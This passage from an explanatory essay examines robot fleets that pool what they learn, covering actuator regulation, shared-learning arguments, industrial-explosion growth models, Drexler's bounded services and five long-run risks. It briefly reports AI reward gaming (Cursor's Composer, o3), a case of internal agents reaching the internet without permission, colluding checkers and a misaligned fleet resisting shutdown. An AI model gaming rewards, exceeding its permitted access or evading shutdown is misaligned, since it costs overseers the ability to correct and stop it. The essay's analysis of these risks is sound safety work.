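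### Regulating the machine instead of the run

The remaining option is to regulate the point at which a model gains control of *actuators*, the motors, valves and other parts that let a machine move things. Before a robot could run a new control policy in public, its operator would have to name a responsible person, show test results for that version and fit an off switch that works without the software. The rules for machinery and vehicles already contain parts of such a system.

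A threshold on training computation would probably never apply to the imagined fleet. The fleet's policy has 3 billion weights, so it would take about 560 trillion training tokens to reach $10^{25}$ operations. That is 38 times as many as DeepSeek used to train its 671-billion-weight v3 model. The number of operations is also a poor measure of the harm that 10,000 moving machines could do.

The robots are much easier to find than a training run. Each one works in a particular place, under that place's laws, and somebody has to charge and repair it. Somebody also has to build every additional robot, while people can copy weights at almost no cost. An authority can therefore restrict the robots without knowing where their software was trained.

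Suppose the fleet's operator replaced the robots' policy with one trained by an open network. Perhaps nobody could say whose data went into it or order the network to stop training. The operator would still need the same permits, and a city could immediately order the robots off its pavements. The network would keep training and robots elsewhere would keep using its policy, but the city would have dealt with the danger on its own streets.

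This approach does not address models that cause harm through a screen, for example by writing malicious software or deceiving people. It must also apply to every update, not only the first version. A permit cannot stop a hacker from taking over machines that are already on the street, so the rules would also have to cover the security of their connections.

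## Judging what learning at world scale would change

A city can order 10,000 delivery robots off its pavements. Removing millions of machines would be much harder if they built, repaired and transported most of what its residents use. Some researchers expect machines that pool their experience to reach that scale quickly, because each would help all the others improve. Others expect the gains to run out, or to be shared among many separate systems.

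### Copies that share what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton makes the best-known case that shared learning is a new kind of advantage in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023). He starts from the fact that any suitable computer can run an exact copy of a digital model. A person's knowledge depends on their particular brain and dies with it, and teaching it to others is slow. Thousands of digital copies can each train on different data and then average their weight changes, so that every copy benefits from all the data.

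In an interview clip, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they share what they have learned. That is as much text as 250,000 long books, at about 4 million bits each. But the number of bits doesn't show how much was learned, because a robot that has learned about one new doorway sends as many as one that has learned a trade.

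Averaging also requires nearly identical copies. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, limits this kind of sharing to "homogeneous" systems. Different machines can still share recordings, but the report warns that watching another agent may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. Suppose a robot slows at a corner because it hears a siren, but its recording has no sound. Another robot that learns from the recording may learn to always slow at that corner.

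Hinton's examples, GPT-4 and Gemini, did most of their learning during training, before anyone used them. Copies used by different companies do not usually combine what they learn there. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that combining these lessons could cause a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" without further progress in algorithms (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*). If 1,000 copies each spent a year in a different job and merged what they had learned without loss, every copy would have 1,000 years of experience.

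The newsletter Interconnects replied to Patel that systems with longer working memory and more computing power would soon look as if they were learning continually. Such systems could share written notes instead of weights. A note that a side door is locked after six takes a few dozen bytes, compared with 6 gigabytes for a full update to the imagined policy. Notes work well for facts like this, but they would not teach a robot to balance on ice. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel still counted sharing between copies as a key advantage of future systems, but stressed that models had no robust and efficient way to learn a particular company's work on the job.

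### Learning from experience instead of from people

Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI must increasingly learn from the results of its own actions, because imitating people cannot teach a model what no person knows. They point to AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

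Some researchers expect future agents to learn over years rather than in short conversations, and to act directly on computers and machines. Their reward would come from the measured results of their actions, rather than from a person's opinion of an action before its result is known. A health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, while the user's comments gradually changed how much each measurement counted. A delivery fleet could learn from punctuality, energy use and complaints in the same way.

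A model can game a measured reward, as Cursor's Composer did with broken tool calls. Silver and Sutton answer that people can correct a reward step by step when they see it causing harm, though they concede that this does not guarantee alignment. Their answer is reasonable for a problem like late parcels, but weaker for harm that nobody reports or that becomes irreversible before people can correct the reward.

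Both authors have since founded companies to pursue the idea. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Khurram Javed, the founders of Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations.

This thesis partly conflicts with Hinton's. An agent that keeps changing its own weights for years is no longer identical to the other copies, and averaging works badly on networks whose weights have become very different. The copies would have to either synchronise often, which limits how far each can adapt to its own surroundings, or share recordings and notes instead of weights.

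### From better robots to more robots

The case for very fast growth combines these ideas into a loop. Robots produce experience as they work, and training on that experience improves their policy. Better robots earn more, so their owners buy more robots, which produce more experience. If robots can also build robots, a shortage of workers no longer limits how many can be made.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast that step could go. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Binder also estimates that production could double about once a year if robots did all the work and nearly all output went into more machines and factories. This estimate uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today people consume about four-fifths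 of what the economy produces, partly because extra factories would have no one to staff them.

The start would be slower, because few of the necessary machines exist. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, divide such an industrial explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then automated industry reproduces itself, and finally machines build products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for output eventually doubling every week.

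Binder's calculation assumes AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, which Binder says current systems are not close to doing. The calculation also assumes no new technology, so the yearly doubling does not depend on robots learning from one another. Pooled learning matters more for making robots competent enough to start the doubling, and for speeding it up later.

Even that role could be smaller than the loop suggests. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that AI researchers working inside data centres will invent learning methods that need no more examples than a person does. For each job, 1,000 people could then supply 300 years of experience by recording their work for four months. If Forethought is right, a huge fleet would have little advantage in learning ordinary work, but it would still have an advantage in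 learning about rare events. Three hundred working years are about 600,000 hours, so an event that happens once in 10 million hours would have only a 6% chance of being recorded. The imagined fleet would encounter it about every four months.

### When the loop speeds up and when it levels off

A simple model can show what the loop depends on. Suppose a fleet starts with $N_0$ robots and now has $N$, and that its yearly growth rate is

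$$r(N)=r_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{\lambda\beta-\gamma}\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

Here $r_0$ sets the initial growth rate. The parameter $\lambda$ is the share of the experience from additional robots that is new, from 0 if they only repeat what others have recorded to 1 if none of it overlaps. The parameter $\beta$ measures how strongly new experience raises the growth each robot can pay for, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly expansion gets harder as the best sites and cheapest materials run out. $K$ is the largest fleet that demand, resources and the law allow.

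While the fleet is far smaller than $K$, the sign of the exponent $\lambda\beta-\gamma$ determines how the doubling time changes. If it is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If it is zero, the doubling time stays constant and growth is exponential. If it is negative, each doubling takes longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| $\lambda\beta-\gamma$ | Tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings take | Twenty doublings take |
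|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 6 months | 7.5 years | 11 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| −0.1 | 22 months | 14 years | 42 years |

Ten doublings would turn 10,000 robots into 10 million, and twenty would make 10 billion, more than one for every person alive. With the exponent at +0.1 and no upper limit, the formula gives an infinite number of robots within 15 years. That is impossible, so something must slow growth first. Genewein and colleagues explain that such limits usually turn explosive growth into an S-shaped curve. In the model, the last factor halves the growth rate when the fleet reaches half of $K$, and cuts it to a tenth at 90%.

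Small changes can determine which of these outcomes occurs. Suppose doubling the fleet brings 62% more new experience ($\lambda=0.7$), and doubling that experience raises growth by 7% ($\beta=0.1$). If each doubling of the fleet also makes further expansion about 5% harder ($\gamma=0.07$), the speed-up disappears. Nobody has measured these numbers for a fleet that does many kinds of work, but there is evidence about what affects them.

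As a fleet grows, new robots increasingly repeat what others have recorded. A fleet of 10 million would encounter a once-in-10-million-hours event eight times a day, and after the first few hundred examples, each new one would teach it little. Its success rate at any one task also can't exceed 100%. The 96-robot policy for packaging phones already succeeded 98.3% of the time, so a perfect policy would package less than 2% more phones in the same number of attempts. Further gains would have to come from working faster or learning new tasks.

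Learning new tasks can damage old skills if both use the same weights, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Sutton considers it "totally curable". Even if it is, the weights can hold only a limited amount. Assuming fifty-fold video compression, the data that the imagined fleet records in a day is about 6,000 times the size of its 6-gigabyte policy. Operators may therefore need a much larger policy, or separate policies for different kinds of work, though separate policies would reduce how much the robots learn from one another.

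Physical trials also take time. Silver and Sutton note that a new drug still needs real-world trials, and suggest that this could naturally slow AI's self-improvement. A million robots can collect a normal year's worth of driving hours in a day, but they still have to wait for winter to practise on snow. Software research has less of this delay. According to a September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, including Hinton, the share of AI research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August (reported in Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). The growth loop could therefore speed up in software well before it does in factories.

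The leader may not be able to keep what its fleet has learned to itself. A rival could buy one robot, show it many scenes, and train another model to imitate its responses. Digital models can learn from each other this way far faster than people can teach each other, although the copy may miss the reasons behind the behaviour. Companies may also refuse to share their data with AI developers. Forethought thinks developers could persuade them by training a separate model for each company, but acknowledges that learning would then be slower than if the companies pooled their data.

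### Many services instead of one agent

Pooling experience does not have to produce a single agent with its own aims. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler describes AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some of these services would design and improve others. Together they could do what people expect of a superintelligent agent, without any one of them pursuing long-term goals in the world.

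Drexler separates the process that learns from the product that performs a task. A translation service, for example, needs broad knowledge of the world, but its job ends when it delivers the text. Similarly, recordings from the delivery fleet could train one service to plan routes, another to open doors and a third to detect people. The route planner would receive an address, return a route and stop. Its training would give it no reward for staying switched on or acquiring more robots.

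Drexler also argues that developers can prevent AI systems from colluding by giving them different training, information and tasks, and having them check one another. The checking works best if the systems make different mistakes. Suppose a checker misses 10% of the dangerous routes that a route planner proposes. Adding a second checker with the same miss rate but independent errors reduces the misses to 1%. If both checkers are small adapters on the same pretrained model and miss the same routes, the misses stay at 10%.

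Central training can therefore weaken the separation between services, even if they have different names and tasks. The services may share a fault, as Waymo's cars did at closed freeway lanes, or a learned tendency to seek reward, like that of the late versions of o3. Genewein and colleagues point out that copies of one agent could coordinate closely on a goal. They also discuss how a market of separate AI services might start to act as a group agent, much as a company can pursue aims that none of its employees chose.

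Drexler's alternative looks technically sound for the imagined fleet, whose robots deliver parcels and don't need to plan a decade ahead. Competition is a bigger obstacle, because an agent that learns for years and handles a whole job, as Silver and Sutton propose, may be cheaper to run than many services with a check at every handover. Someone would have to decide that the extra safety was worth paying for, and keep at least some of the checking services on models with different origins.

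### Five long-run risks

An operator could use robots' cameras for surveillance. This would require robots that can recognise individuals, and one party able to send a search to all of them without anyone else being able to refuse it. Keeping the recordings on the robots would not prevent this, because each robot could compare faces itself and report only the matches. If 10,000 robots each passed 500 people a day, they would check 5 million faces. Even with one false match per 100,000 faces, they would wrongly report 50 people a day.

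**Dependence** on robots becomes dangerous if people cannot do without what the robots provide but can no longer do the work themselves, and the robots can all fail together. The skills could disappear quite quickly. If a city stops hiring couriers and 7% of them leave each year, about half remain after ten years. The city could pay some people to keep doing the work, but this would look wasteful as long as the robots ran well.

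**Concentrated command of physical force** requires robots that can do the work of soldiers or police, and a command system that lets a few people direct them all. Human soldiers can refuse an order, but robots running one policy would probably all respond the same way. Binder argues that governments have been accountable partly because they need citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation could remove this need, much as oil money already does in some countries. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in an industrial explosion.

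They also consider whether one country could come to produce more than the rest of the world combined. Suppose it begins with a fifth of world output and doubles its production every year while everyone else grows by 3%. It would overtake the others combined in just over two years. If the others also started doubling after two years, it would stay at slightly less than half of world output. The outcome depends heavily on how quickly others can copy the technology and obtain the machines.

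**Diversity would fall** if most machines ran one model, or close imitations of it, and their owners stopped trying alternatives. If ten independently trained policies each have a 20% chance of discovering a better way to unload a lorry, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If all ten are copies that search in the same way, it is only 20%. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of similar models can gain from working together. Imitation helps rivals catch up with a dominant company, but it would make this risk worse.

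The last risk is a **misaligned system with many actuators**. Such a system would need aims that conflict with people's, the ability to pursue them across many machines, and a way to stop people from switching those machines off. A policy that only turns images into arm movements probably has no such aims. A general planner that directs a fleet is a more plausible risk, especially if it can write updates or obtain passwords. According to Stan, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without permission in an incident this year. This is an example of software agents escaping their limits in large numbers, but not of agents taking control of robots.

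Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% risk that AI will cause human extinction within decades. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, objected that this figure is not grounded in science. Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang is right that no body of past cases supports the number. But that uncertainty does not show that the risk is negligible, and the more machines a system controls, the more important it is to be able to stop them without relying on that system.

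### What refusing to pool would cost

The possible benefits are also large. According to the September paper, automated research could bring medical cures forward by years. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. Full automation could make this possible within about a decade, if the people who controlled the machines chose to share what the machines made.

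Pooling can prevent harm too. If each of 10,000 robots had to run into a glass door before learning to recognise one, there would be 10,000 collisions. A fleet that shared the lesson might need only a few dozen. An operator can share these lessons while keeping face recognition off its robots and leaving each site with its own off switch, so sharing need not involve identifying the people nearby or giving one person command of every robot. Independent companies could also exchange recordings of rare hazards but train different models on them, so that lessons spread without every machine acquiring the same faults.
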